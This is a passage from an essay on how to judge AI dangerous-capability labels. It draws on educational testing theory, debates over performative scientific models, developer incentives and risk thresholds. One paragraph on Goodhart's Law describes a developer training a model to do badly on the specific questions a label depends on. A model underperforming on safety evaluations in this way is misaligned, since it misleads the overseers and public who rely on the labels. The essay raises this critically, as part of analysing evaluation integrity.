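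In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), Cizek separates the meaning of test scores from their use and requires evidence about both. He says testers must answer two questions: "What do these scores mean?" and "Should these test scores be used for X?" He calls work on the first question "validation" and work on the second "justification". One of his examples is a biology exam that pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Evidence that the exam matches the curriculum doesn't show that schools should deny diplomas to pupils who fail it, and the exam might not measure biology even if the requirement persuaded more pupils to stay in school.

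Cizek thinks that scores must have a sound meaning before their use can be justified, but that this isn't enough. In the recall case, the scores don't mean what the developer thinks they mean, so their use can't be justified. In the access case they do, but the developer still hasn't justified its use of them. To justify a use, he suggests considering its consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness, and he recommends borrowing methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes work. Curlew's developer would have to ask, for example, whether it could admit vetted laboratories, and whether those outside rich countries would find the vetting harder to pass.

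He allows one exception to the separation. In an experiment he takes from the psychologist Robert Guion, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The women were faster because they had shorter arms on average and the men were cramped. The men's higher failure rate, a consequence of the test, revealed that it measured arm length as well as packing speed. The women did pack faster under those conditions, but the testers had misinterpreted the scores.

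The effects of a label can occasionally provide this sort of evidence about a model. Suppose Curlew's developer thinks there is a 60% chance that it can help amateurs, then lets ten vetted laboratories use it to teach new staff a harmless protocol. None of the trainees succeeds. If each trainee had an independent 30% chance of succeeding with a capable model and a 5% chance with an incapable one, the probability that Curlew is capable falls from 60% to about 7%. Ten letters complaining about delayed vaccines would leave the probability at 60%, even if the delays were a good reason to change the rule.

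### Shepard's reply and Kane's chain of claims

Shepard defends the broader definition of validity used in the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish. That definition treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for proposed uses. The 1999 edition already listed consequences as one of five sources of evidence for validity. A presentation from the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees America's national school tests, calls them the most controversial of the five.

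Shepard's argument is partly about what the public expects. Testing experts taught courts, parents and policymakers to rely on the word "valid", and most of these people take it to mean roughly that a test is adequate for its purpose. Shepard says that using a narrower meaning now would be a "bait-and-switch". Shepard's example is a 1971 US Supreme Court ruling against a company that used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on black people, and the company lacked evidence that test results were related to job performance. For Shepard, the ruling illustrates why measuring intelligence well isn't enough if an employer uses the result to choose workers.

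Shepard makes a similar argument about IQ tests and special education. An IQ test might be good enough for research on how alcohol in pregnancy affects children's thinking but not valid for placing children in special classes. In 1982 a National Research Council panel, which Messick helped to lead, asked whether those placements led to better teaching. By the panel's reasoning, as Shepard recounts it, even a good measure of reading couldn't be valid for placing children if the placements didn't work. This goes further than the condition Messick stated in 1995, because the test could be judged invalid for that use even if the fault lay entirely in the teaching.

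Shepard would therefore probably say that the trial in the access case wasn't valid for deciding whose questions to block. She excludes some things from validity, such as the price of a test, but she does see a validity problem if pupils do badly because they don't know how to use the computer. She also thinks Messick's table was a mistake, because it encouraged people to separate things that he believed belonged together.

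She is surely right that testers have to know what a test is for before they can design it. A developer that wants to know whether Curlew helps amateurs must decide which amateurs to recruit and which tasks to give them. But this doesn't quite answer Cizek. A hospital that isolates patients above 38°C may want a thermometer that is especially precise around that temperature. The thermometer would still be accurate even if isolation turned out to be useless.

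*On Consequential Validity* proposes a broader idea of what a test includes, without taking sides. In its example, a consultant sets up a good set of recruitment tests and finds a year later that managers have been making poor choices, perhaps because they misunderstood the reports. On this view, the reports and the managers' training are parts of the test, so the consultant would have to improve them. The same view would make AI developers responsible for how they word a label. For example, when Fortune reported OpenAI's precautionary label for ChatGPT agent as a finding, OpenAI would have had a reason to rewrite the label even if its evaluators had done nothing wrong.

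Michael Kane's approach makes the broad definition easier to use. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks testers to write down every claim that connects the scores to the final conclusion or decision, and to check whether each is plausible. Shepard recounts an earlier example of Kane's, in which a college uses a test to place students in either calculus or remedial algebra. The college must assume that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra and that the remedial course teaches it. It must also assume that students with high scores wouldn't do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first, because if they would, the college should send everybody to that course.

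Curlew's developer would have to write down a similar chain:

1. Curlew would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
2. A model that does well on them can coach a beginner through laboratory work.
3. Such coaching would significantly help an amateur to make a weapon.
4. Blocking every question about viruses is a good response.

The recall case fails at step 2. In the access case, the developer's trial replaces the textbook questions and supports the first three steps, but step 4 fails. Doubts also accumulate from step to step. If the developer is 90% sure of each of the first three steps, and the doubts are independent, it should be only 73% sure of all three. That may still be enough to act on, but the developer shouldn't describe the conclusion as 90% certain.

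Kane's assumption about strong students has a counterpart for labels. A developer that applies safeguards only to labelled models assumes that the others wouldn't also benefit from them. This may be false if a safeguard is cheap and causes little inconvenience, and the developer should then apply it to every model without waiting for a label.

### From school tests to machine-learning benchmarks

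Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to AI benchmarks, though not to danger labels. They list five kinds of inference that people draw from benchmark scores and give conditions for each. Three of them are about a model's ability. People make a *generalization* inference when they use a model's score on a sample of questions to estimate its performance on similar ones, and an *extrapolation* inference when they extend the estimate to other benchmarks. A *conceptualization* inference goes from benchmarks to the task itself, which requires that the questions capture the task, the data represent it properly and the scoring reflects success.

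Their study of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, shows why these inferences need separate evidence. When researchers rebuilt the benchmark with new pictures collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better much more firmly than claims about how good they are. This is a problem for capability labels, because most thresholds describe a level of ability, not a place in a ranking. A model that scores just above a pass mark on one set of questions could fall below it on another, equally fair set.

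A test's scoring rule can also be flawed. ImageNet counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses, so a model could get full marks for "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan". A biology test that gave Curlew credit whenever one of its five suggestions was right would have a similar flaw, because a beginner may not know which suggestion to follow.

A *decision* inference goes from a claim about ability to a rule for acting on it. Following Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the rule reflect the costs and benefits of acting, that it be fair to different groups, and that it not have undesirable effects on the wider system compared with alternative rules. They regard the consequences as an essential part of a full validity analysis. But they also say that a valid interpretation doesn't justify a use, and that rejecting a use needn't undermine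 the interpretation. (The fifth inference, about whether an outcome is predictable at all, doesn't arise for Curlew.)

Comparing the developer's rule with alternatives makes the access case easier to judge. Suppose the rule blocks 400 harmless questions and two dangerous ones a week, and exempting vetted laboratories would reduce the harmless questions blocked to 40 while still blocking both dangerous ones. The developer should then add the exemption, however much it fears an attack. If the exemption would let one of the dangerous questions through, the developer would have to decide whether answering 360 more harmless questions was worth that risk, and more testing of Curlew wouldn't settle that question.

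Freiesleben and Zezulka also think the causal account of Borsboom and his colleagues is compatible with Kane's. The causal account concerns what makes a measurement valid, while Kane's concerns how people can justify the conclusions they draw from it. A developer could use both by claiming that Curlew's capability caused its results and then giving reasons to believe it.

### What each view calls invalid

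| View | Recall case | Access case |
|---|---|---|
| Messick | The interpretation. The lost research counts against validity because a faulty measurement caused it | Not the interpretation. The harm is a policy problem, though the use still needs relevant evidence |
| Popham | The inference from the scores to the label | Nothing |
| Borsboom and colleagues | The test, as a measure of this capability | Nothing |
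| Cizek | The meaning given to the scores, so no use that depends on it is justified | Nothing is invalid, but the use is unjustified |
| Shepard | The test, for this label and this restriction | Probably the test, for deciding whose questions to block |
| Kane | The step from textbook answers to laboratory coaching | The step from the capability to the blocking rule |
| Freiesleben and Zezulka | The conceptualization inference | The decision inference |

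Everyone in the table could agree on how to fix both cases. In the recall case, the developer should replace the test and reconsider the label. In the access case, it should keep the label and change the rule. Nobody thinks the laboratory's loss is evidence about what Curlew can do, except in the indirect way the golf-ball experiment illustrates, or that an accurate test makes a bad rule acceptable.

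The choice of words can still affect what people do. Cizek warns that when one word covers both meaning and use, testers tend to do too little work on either, and the loudest or best-funded people decide which uses are legitimate. Calling an AI label invalid could also mislead readers. If critics did so in the access case, many readers would conclude that Curlew was harmless, and the developer might be pressed to withdraw a true warning when it only needed to restore a vaccine laboratory's access.

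Shepard's worry applies in the opposite direction, because a developer could announce that it had validated its biology test and the public might assume that the restrictions based on the test were sensible too. Cizek's separate words seem safer for capability labels, provided that developers report on both subjects. Curlew's developer could say that its trial supports the finding about amateurs, but that it has not yet justified blocking every question about viruses.

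## What happens when labels are chosen for their effects?

In the invented case of Plover, a label issued on almost no evidence led to the controls that later stopped a theft. This was luck, because the developer had no reason to expect a theft. But someone who judges labels only by their effects can still give developers clear advice, which is to estimate the likely effects of each possible label and issue the one with the best expected results.

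The case for choosing labels for their effects is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. A developer that restricts a harmless model can lift the restrictions a month later, but it can't recall weights it has published or reverse an epidemic. Good evidence also tends to arrive late. The results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, came out when developers already had newer models. And a label may be the only thing that triggers safeguards. If a company pays for extra security only when its committee reports a dangerous capability, employees who are worried but can't prove anything can get that security only by having the model labeled dangerous.

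Irreversible harm and late evidence are good reasons to act early, but a developer can already do that with a precautionary label, without claiming to have found anything. Judging labels by their effects alone changes the advice only when a precautionary label wouldn't work. Suppose Plover's board will pay for security only if the committee reports a finding. The committee could argue for a better policy, but if it lost, the effects-only standard could require it to report a finding it hadn't made.

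Under the same standard, developers would sometimes have to deny real dangers. In an earlier example, a group of attackers got the idea of using an AI model from the true label on Heron. If announcing that Heron was harmless would have kept them away, that announcement might be the right choice under the effects-only standard, at least until the safeguards were ready. But if a laboratory believed the announcement, it might give Heron to people it would otherwise have refused.

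### What people learn from a label

Whether a false finding is worth issuing depends partly on how it changes what other labels mean. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. An accurate labeller catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly labels 10% of the harmless ones. A precautionary labeller acts on weaker evidence, so it catches 98% of the dangerous models but also labels half of the harmless ones. A budget-driven labeller tests as well as the accurate one, but also reports a finding whenever its security team is short of money, which happens for half of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones.

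| | Accurate | Precautionary | Budget-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models labelled | 180 of 200 | 196 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Harmless models labelled | 80 of 800 | 400 of 800 | 440 of 800 |
| Chance that a labelled model is dangerous | 69% | 33% | 30% |
| Chance that an unlabelled model is dangerous | 2.7% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

When a labeller is precautionary, a label is weaker evidence of danger, but the lack of a label is stronger evidence of safety. Which matters more depends on who is using the labels. A hospital that would give up a model only if it was more likely than not to be dangerous should act on the accurate labeller's labels and can ignore the precautionary labeller's. A regulator that lets companies publish weights only when the chance of danger is below 2% can rely on the lack of a label from the precautionary labeller, but not from the accurate one.

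The precautionary labeller issues 320 more false labels than the accurate one and misses 16 fewer capabilities. It therefore does less harm overall only if a missed capability is more than 20 times as bad as a false label, so precaution isn't always the better policy, even for someone who cares only about results.

A precautionary label misleads people only if they don't know it is precautionary. A reader who knows that a developer labels on weak evidence will take its label to mean a 33% chance of danger. If she mistakes the developer for the accurate labeller, she will think the chance is 69%. If she thinks the two policies are equally likely, her best estimate is 44%, which is too high for the precautionary developer and too low for the accurate one. The developer can prevent these errors by publishing its standard of proof. Doing so won't weaken its safeguards, because they don't depend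 on readers misinterpreting the label.

The budget-driven labeller has no such remedy, because a board that knew how it reached its findings would stop paying. Its labels are also slightly weaker evidence of danger than the precautionary labeller's, and its clearances are no more reassuring than the accurate labeller's. It misses 10 dangerous models instead of 20, but only because it labels so many models without regard to the evidence. A false finding about Plover would therefore also harm people trying to decide how seriously to take the next label.

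Choosing labels for their effects would also make later labels less effective. The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a scientific claim's power to change what it describes depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. Even honest precaution can reduce that acceptance. Suppose a missed capability is 100 times as bad as a false label. If people act on every label, the accurate policy does 2,080 units of harm per 1,000 models and the precautionary policy does 800. But if people ignore more than about one in fifteen labels issued under the precautionary policy, while still acting on every label issued under the accurate one, the precautionary policy does more harm.

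### Is changing behaviour a legitimate aim?

Philosophers argued about a similar question after the COVID-19 pandemic began, though they were writing about epidemiological models and not AI labels. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London projected that demand for critical care beds in the UK would far exceed supply, even with measures to slow the epidemic. The government drastically changed its strategy as soon as the report came out. As van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, point out, the new restrictions then steered the epidemic away from the projected outcome, and critics called the model too pessimistic. (That was unfair, because the modellers had projected what would happen without those restrictions.)

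Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging epidemic models partly by whether they changed the epidemic for the better. They compare the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient about smoking. Nobody thinks she is a bad doctor because she can't say exactly when he would have died. But the researchers would consider a model's effects only afterwards, when assessing what it did for society. They say modellers shouldn't consider those effects when building, choosing or publishing a model, and call doing so "wishful modelling". One reason, according to LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021), is that people disagree about which outcomes are desirable.

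Winsberg and Harvard (2022), in *Purposes and duties in scientific modelling*, are stricter, holding that changing behaviour "is never a legitimate purpose for a model" (a line both van Basshuysen and Ortmann quote). The public and its representatives need to know a measure's likely harms and benefits before they can decide whether it is worthwhile. A modeller who publishes an unlikely worst case to keep people at home makes that decision for them. If he relies on his own inflated figures, he also makes it without that knowledge. This objection fits Plover well, because the board thought it was learning about a model when the committee had already decided how the board should spend its money.

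Both sides accept that people should judge a model by how well it suits its purpose. Winsberg himself writes that a model's adequacy for its purpose matters first, rather than its truth. They disagree about which purposes are acceptable.

Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, defends changing behaviour as a legitimate purpose of a scientific model. His main example is mechanism design, a branch of economics in which researchers devise rules for auctions, school places and organ donation. They model how people would behave under certain rules, then try to make the real institution resemble the model. They succeed if, for example, more patients get transplants.

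He argues that this kind of success requires more than accurate prediction. Suppose modellers correctly predict that vaccination will reach a target once people are paid to get vaccinated. The payments may still have achieved nothing, if people would have got vaccinated anyway to protect their families. Similarly, a forecast of few incidents in the year after a model is labelled may be correct even if the label had no effect.

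In reply to Winsberg and Harvard, van Basshuysen says officials can still weigh costs and benefits properly, because they see a model's results before anyone has acted on them. He also thinks a published model can help individuals judge their own risks. But he grants that a modeller who exaggerated a disease's dangers to increase vaccination would be acting illegitimately, even if society ended up better off.

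Both sides would therefore condemn a false finding about Plover. They disagree about truthful statements that people make to change behaviour. Suppose Heron's developer publishes a well-supported label partly because it hopes companies selling synthetic DNA will check their customers more carefully. Van Basshuysen's view allows this. Winsberg and Harvard's "never" seems to forbid it, if we apply it to labels, although it is hard to see how the developer has wronged anyone by telling the truth.

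Labels are only partly comparable to auction rules, however, because people read "Heron has crossed the threshold" as a report about Heron, while bidders know they are reading rules. The restrictions attached to the label are much more like auction rules, and the developer can openly design them to get good results.

Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, identifies four things that can be wrong with steering people through scientific claims. Scientists may hide that they are steering anyone, take on a role that belongs to politicians or other decision-makers, misdescribe what they are studying, or push for an outcome that some of the people affected don't want. Plover's committee hides its aim, takes over the board's decision and misdescribes Plover, and the board may not want the result. Heron's developer doesn't misdescribe anything, and it can state its aim. It may still be pushing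 for checks that the DNA companies don't want, but the companies can argue openly with the developer.

Ortmann also rejects the rule that scientists should consider effects only afterwards. A doctor, for example, warns her patient because she hopes he will change his habits. If scientists have good reason to expect a statement to have large effects, pretending otherwise would be irresponsible. He concludes that steering needn't be paternalistic, and that when scientists can't avoid a paternalistic choice, one of the options must be justifiable.

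A developer may fear that announcing a dangerous capability will give attackers an idea, but staying silent has effects too. It can reasonably consider these effects when deciding when to speak, how much detail to give and whom to tell first. But they don't give it a reason to report a finding it hasn't made.

### Reasons to hide a danger and reasons to advertise it

Plover's committee wanted to protect people, but developers also have commercial reasons to prefer one label to another. These reasons can lead them to overstate or understate a model's dangerous capabilities.

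A label can delay a release and drive away customers, so a developer has a reason to stay below the threshold. Many experts worry about this. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score of all. The experts also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within acceptable limits (1.44), and they firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43).

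They also agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's Law (1.20), the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a developer that knew a label depended on 200 particular biology questions could train its model to do badly on them while leaving most of its other biological skills intact.

These are opinions about incentives, and they don't show that any developer has distorted a label. Almost everyone would agree that conflicts of interest *can* influence a threshold, so we can learn little from the high score about how often they do. Only about 118 people answered that part of the survey. Its list of seven possible challenges included that companies may downplay risks but not that they may exaggerate them, so we can't use it to compare the two worries. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive.

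Private-sector respondents were less supportive than other respondents of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33). They may have been protecting their employers, or they may have known more about the practical difficulties.

A developer may also gain from making its model sound dangerous. In *Constructing Capabilities*, Grill (2024) treats tests of AI products partly as performances that companies put on to win attention, scientific legitimacy and investment. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised that the model had beaten the previous best results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. Grill also recounts that an error in a demonstration of Google's Bard chatbot cut the company's value by about $100 billion in a day.

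Grill's examples mostly concern useful abilities, but a dangerous-capability label also signals to investors that a model is powerful. Grill does discuss one practice that concerns danger directly, in which some AI safety initiatives ask experts to forecast when models will reach certain benchmark scores. If models reach those scores earlier than forecast, people can cite the result as evidence that dangerous capabilities are an urgent concern. Grill reports the criticism that this benefits large technology companies by drawing attention away from harms that AI products already cause.

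The criticism may be right about who benefits, but it doesn't show that the evidence is bad. If models reach a score two years before experts expected, the experts underestimated progress on that benchmark. Someone who doubts that the benchmark measures danger needs to check what it tests, whether or not anyone gains from the result. Grill worked from public materials and academic literature. We can learn from these why companies present tests as they do, but not how far a particular danger label departs from a company's private evidence.

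A developer can bias a label in either direction without publishing a false number. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If it publishes only the most reassuring result, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of going unlabeled. Publishing only the most alarming result gives a harmless model the same chance of being labeled dangerous. The errors of real tests of the same ability would overlap, which would lower both figures, but readers would still need to know how many tests the developer ran.

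The restrictions attached to a label affect whether a company is more tempted to overstate a model's danger or to understate it. A label that stops the company from selling the model is an expensive way to get publicity. A chief executive's remark that his new model frightens him costs the company almost nothing, so it is weaker evidence than such a label that the company believes the model is dangerous.

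### Accusations against developers in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. Amodei, its chief executive, replied that the company had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies. Sacks was objecting to Anthropic's warnings and lobbying, not to a capability label. Even if he was right about the motive, the warnings could still be true.

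Critics have more often accused developers of reporting too little. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The delay left early users without information they should have had, but it isn't evidence that the published results were wrong.

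OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. That may well have been true, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But the explanation shows how a company can avoid publishing evidence about a model by putting it in a category that doesn't require any. An outsider who doubted the category would have had little published evidence to challenge it with.

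The accusation closest to a dispute about a label came in February 2026, after OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that it hadn't found this ability in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, that its experts agreed, and that it had complied with the law.

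The disagreement was over how to read the rule and over a second finding, about autonomy, on which the restrictions depended. It wasn't simply about staying below a threshold, since OpenAI had not hidden the High label. OpenAI had an interest in the autonomy finding because a different one would have meant more work before release. That interest is a good reason for someone else to check the finding, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI got it wrong.

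To show distortion, critics would need to find a gap between what a developer reported and what its evidence supported. Dated drafts might show that staff changed a pass mark after seeing the scores. Outside testers with the same access might repeatedly find more danger than the developer reported, or less. Even then, the critics would have to rule out honest differences in how the testers and the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

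With enough models, the scores could provide evidence that somebody was nudging the results. Suppose 20 models score close to a pass mark and 16 of them fall just below it. If each was equally likely to land on either side, at least 16 would fall below only about 0.6% of the time, so readers would have good reason to suspect nudging. If only six models score close to the mark, at least five would fall below it about 11% of the time by chance, which is far too often for such a result to prove anything. The second case is much more realistic because developers have so few models near any one threshold.

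Neither concealment nor hype alone explains the labels of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions when they could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive, and they accepted restrictions on their own products. But a developer might be candid about models that are easy to protect and less candid about those that aren't, and someone who saw only the published labels couldn't tell. Of the 98 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the one with the most support (1.56) was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

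## How can a label be judged on both counts?

To verify a label, outsiders need to know what a good one looks like. Suppose a developer applies its biology label to any model that raises novices' success in a laboratory trial by at least 10 percentage points. In a trial of a new model, Avocet, 24 of the 100 novices who use it succeed, compared with 16 of the 100 who don't. The gain is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 19. If the committee had no earlier opinion about the size of the gain, it should put the chance that Avocet has crossed the threshold at about 36%.

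The committee now has to decide what to announce. It could combine accuracy and effects in a single score, treat accuracy as a minimum requirement and decide the rest by effects, or write the rules in advance based on effects and then apply them based on accuracy.

### A single score

The committee could score each announcement out of 100 for accuracy and for effects. Suppose it can either say truthfully that it is treating Avocet as if it had crossed the threshold or report a finding that Avocet has crossed it. The truthful announcement gets 90 for accuracy and 50 for effects. The finding gets 40 for accuracy but 80 for effects, because companies that sell synthetic DNA would respond to it faster. With equal weights, the truthful announcement scores higher, by 70 to 60. If accuracy gets less than 37.5% of the weight, the finding scores higher.

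A score at least makes the committee say how much each standard matters to it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that risk managers in other fields sometimes add up weighted risks in much this way. But they point out that AI's possible harms, which range from cyberattacks to discrimination, may seem impossible to put on one scale. They also think cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when harms can't be quantified.

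Even a committee that could measure everything could issue another label like Plover's, because a large enough benefit could always outweigh a false statement. The total also doesn't show what needs fixing, since a score of 60 could come from a true label with a badly designed filter or from a false label that happened to have good results.

### Accuracy as a minimum

A stricter committee would discard every announcement that didn't fit the evidence, then choose the most useful of the rest. Philosophers have debated a similar rule for science in general. In *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk*, Steel (2010) argues that epistemic values, such as predictive accuracy, are those that help us attain truth. In *Epistemic Priority or Aims of Research?*, Varghese (2022) reads Steel as allowing other values, such as public health, only to break ties between methods or conclusions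 that epistemic values support equally well.

Brown (2013), in *Values in Science beyond Underdetermination and Inductive Risk*, agrees that wishful thinking is a concern but objects to always putting evidence first. As Varghese recounts, Brown points out that evidence is sometimes bad, and that people can have good reasons for their value judgments and can test them. Both points are true, but they give a committee little reason to change a label. If staff contaminated half the samples in a reassuring trial, the contamination is itself evidence against trusting the result. Even well-tested value judgments aren't evidence about the model.

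Varghese also objects that regulatory science has practical aims besides truth, and this is harder to answer. Suppose a year-long trial classifies 91% of models correctly and a two-week test classifies 90%. A rule that considers effects only when accuracy is tied favours the longer trial, even if the model will be on sale for most of that year. A minimum accuracy requirement is more flexible, because a developer that requires only 85% can choose the faster test. But the developer then has to justify requiring 85% rather than 95%, which depends on how bad the errors would be. The committee therefore has to consider consequences to decide whether a test is accurate enough.

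A minimum also allows vague statements such as "we cannot rule out that Avocet has crossed the threshold" and "our trial did not show a gain of 10 points". A developer that wanted to sell Avocet quickly would choose the second. Varghese quotes Steel himself as valuing a true and very informative belief above a true but trivial one. The committee could address the problem by requiring the most informative statement that the evidence supports, which here includes the 36% estimate. It would then use effects to decide smaller matters, such as when to publish and which laboratory details to leave out.

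### A division by stage

Under the third approach, the people who write the rules consider effects before anyone tests the model. They decide how much risk to tolerate, what the safeguards would cost and which error would be worse. In Avocet's case, they choose the 10-point threshold and a standard of proof of 10%, because they think a missed capability would be nine times as bad as a false label. After the trial, the committee asks only whether the evidence meets that standard, ignoring the value of the launch, as Douglas's rule requires. At 36%, the evidence meets the standard, so the committee applies a precautionary label.

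Setting rules in advance suits labels better than the other two approaches, because readers who know the rules can work out what a label implies about the evidence. But the rules can't settle every case. Suppose that five of the 24 successful novices produced samples that assessors could reasonably classify either way. The probability is 36% if all five count as successes, but if they all count as failures, the gain is 3 points and the probability falls to 9.6%, just below the standard. The label then depends on how the assessors classify those five samples, so they have to take the kind of inductive risk that the rule-writers thought they had dealt with.

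The rule-writers could have included a default, such as counting borderline samples as successes. That would settle this case but not ones the rules didn't foresee, such as a novice who finishes correctly but a day late because of a power cut. In such cases, the committee could publish the result under each reading of the rules and ask somebody outside the company to choose between them. Values would still affect the label, but readers could see where they did and how much difference they made.

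### From a tolerable risk to a threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how developers could derive capability thresholds from judgments about harm. They start with a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers then build a risk model, which traces the ways an AI model could lead to the harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

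Avocet's threshold could have come from such a calculation. Suppose a regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious biological attack by amateurs. Analysts expect one group to make a serious attempt with the model's help every ten years. They think a group that can do the laboratory work has a 10% chance of managing everything else. The added risk per year is then roughly 0.1 × 0.1 × the gain in laboratory success. It reaches 0.1 percentage points when the gain is 10 percentage points.

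The result depends heavily on guesses. If a capable group has a 30% chance of managing everything else, the threshold should be 3.3 points, and if it has a 3% chance, the threshold should be 33. Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable risk estimates as the main limitation of risk thresholds. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, because evaluators can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty. A company might even keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, either because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. (It would be wise to announce this before testing a model, since the same reasons would sound much less convincing afterwards.)

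Koessler and colleagues also separate defining a threshold from using it, which is close to the division by stage. Safety guidance often says that benefits can't justify a risk above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues take this to apply to using the threshold, and argue that whoever defines it should always consider benefits. They add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate.

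Rule-writers may also want a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice requires one, to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and later improvements to the model, but that developers often leave it out. Raman, Madkour and colleagues also recommend margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They describe comparing the threshold with either a trial's average gain or the upper end of its confidence interval. Avocet's average gain of 8 points is below the threshold, but the upper end of its interval, at 19, is above it. Raman and colleagues say that an interval that overlaps the threshold should prompt a larger trial.

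A developer that uses several of these precautions may allow for the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 10 points to 5 because trials are imprecise, and also compares the threshold with the upper end of the interval. If 15 of 100 novices succeed with a model and 16 of 100 succeed without it, the upper end is 9 points. The developer would have to label the model even though novices did slightly worse with it than without it. That may be the right policy if the harm is terrible enough, but the developer should choose it knowing that it allows for the uncertainty twice.

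### Who may set the values

No test of Avocet could show that 0.1 percentage points is the right amount of risk to tolerate, and institutions have made very different choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and jurisdiction. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set such limits, and better incentives, because a company doesn't bear most of the harm that its model could do to the public. If regulators don't set limits, Koessler and colleagues think companies should.

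Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For AI, Raman and colleagues want governments to decide how severe a harm society will accept, after consulting experts in areas such as national security and human rights. They want developers to keep their models within those limits.

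However, a regulator with the right to decide may not know enough to decide well. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers. For Avocet, the regulator could set the tolerable risk and estimate how often amateurs will attempt an attack, and independent testers could measure the gain in laboratory success. The company would then control neither the value judgment nor the measurement.

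Regulators don't represent everybody at risk either. An epidemic that began with Avocet's help could kill people in countries whose governments had no part in setting the limit, and too strict a filter could delay a vaccine those countries need. Consultation might give these people some influence, but Ziosi and colleagues find that systematic methods for involving affected groups remain limited or underused.

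### How much to test, and on what assumptions

A larger trial would give a better estimate of Avocet's gain, but it would cost more. EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the tests that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its proposal concerns how much testing a regulator may demand and doesn't cover labels or the restrictions that follow from them.

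Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation suitable if it provides a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to that risk, rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information. The burden includes staff time and computing power, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.

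Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model would succeed. BountyBench resembles the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more reliable statistics, but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues accept that choosing the right balance still requires a normative judgment, which science should inform.

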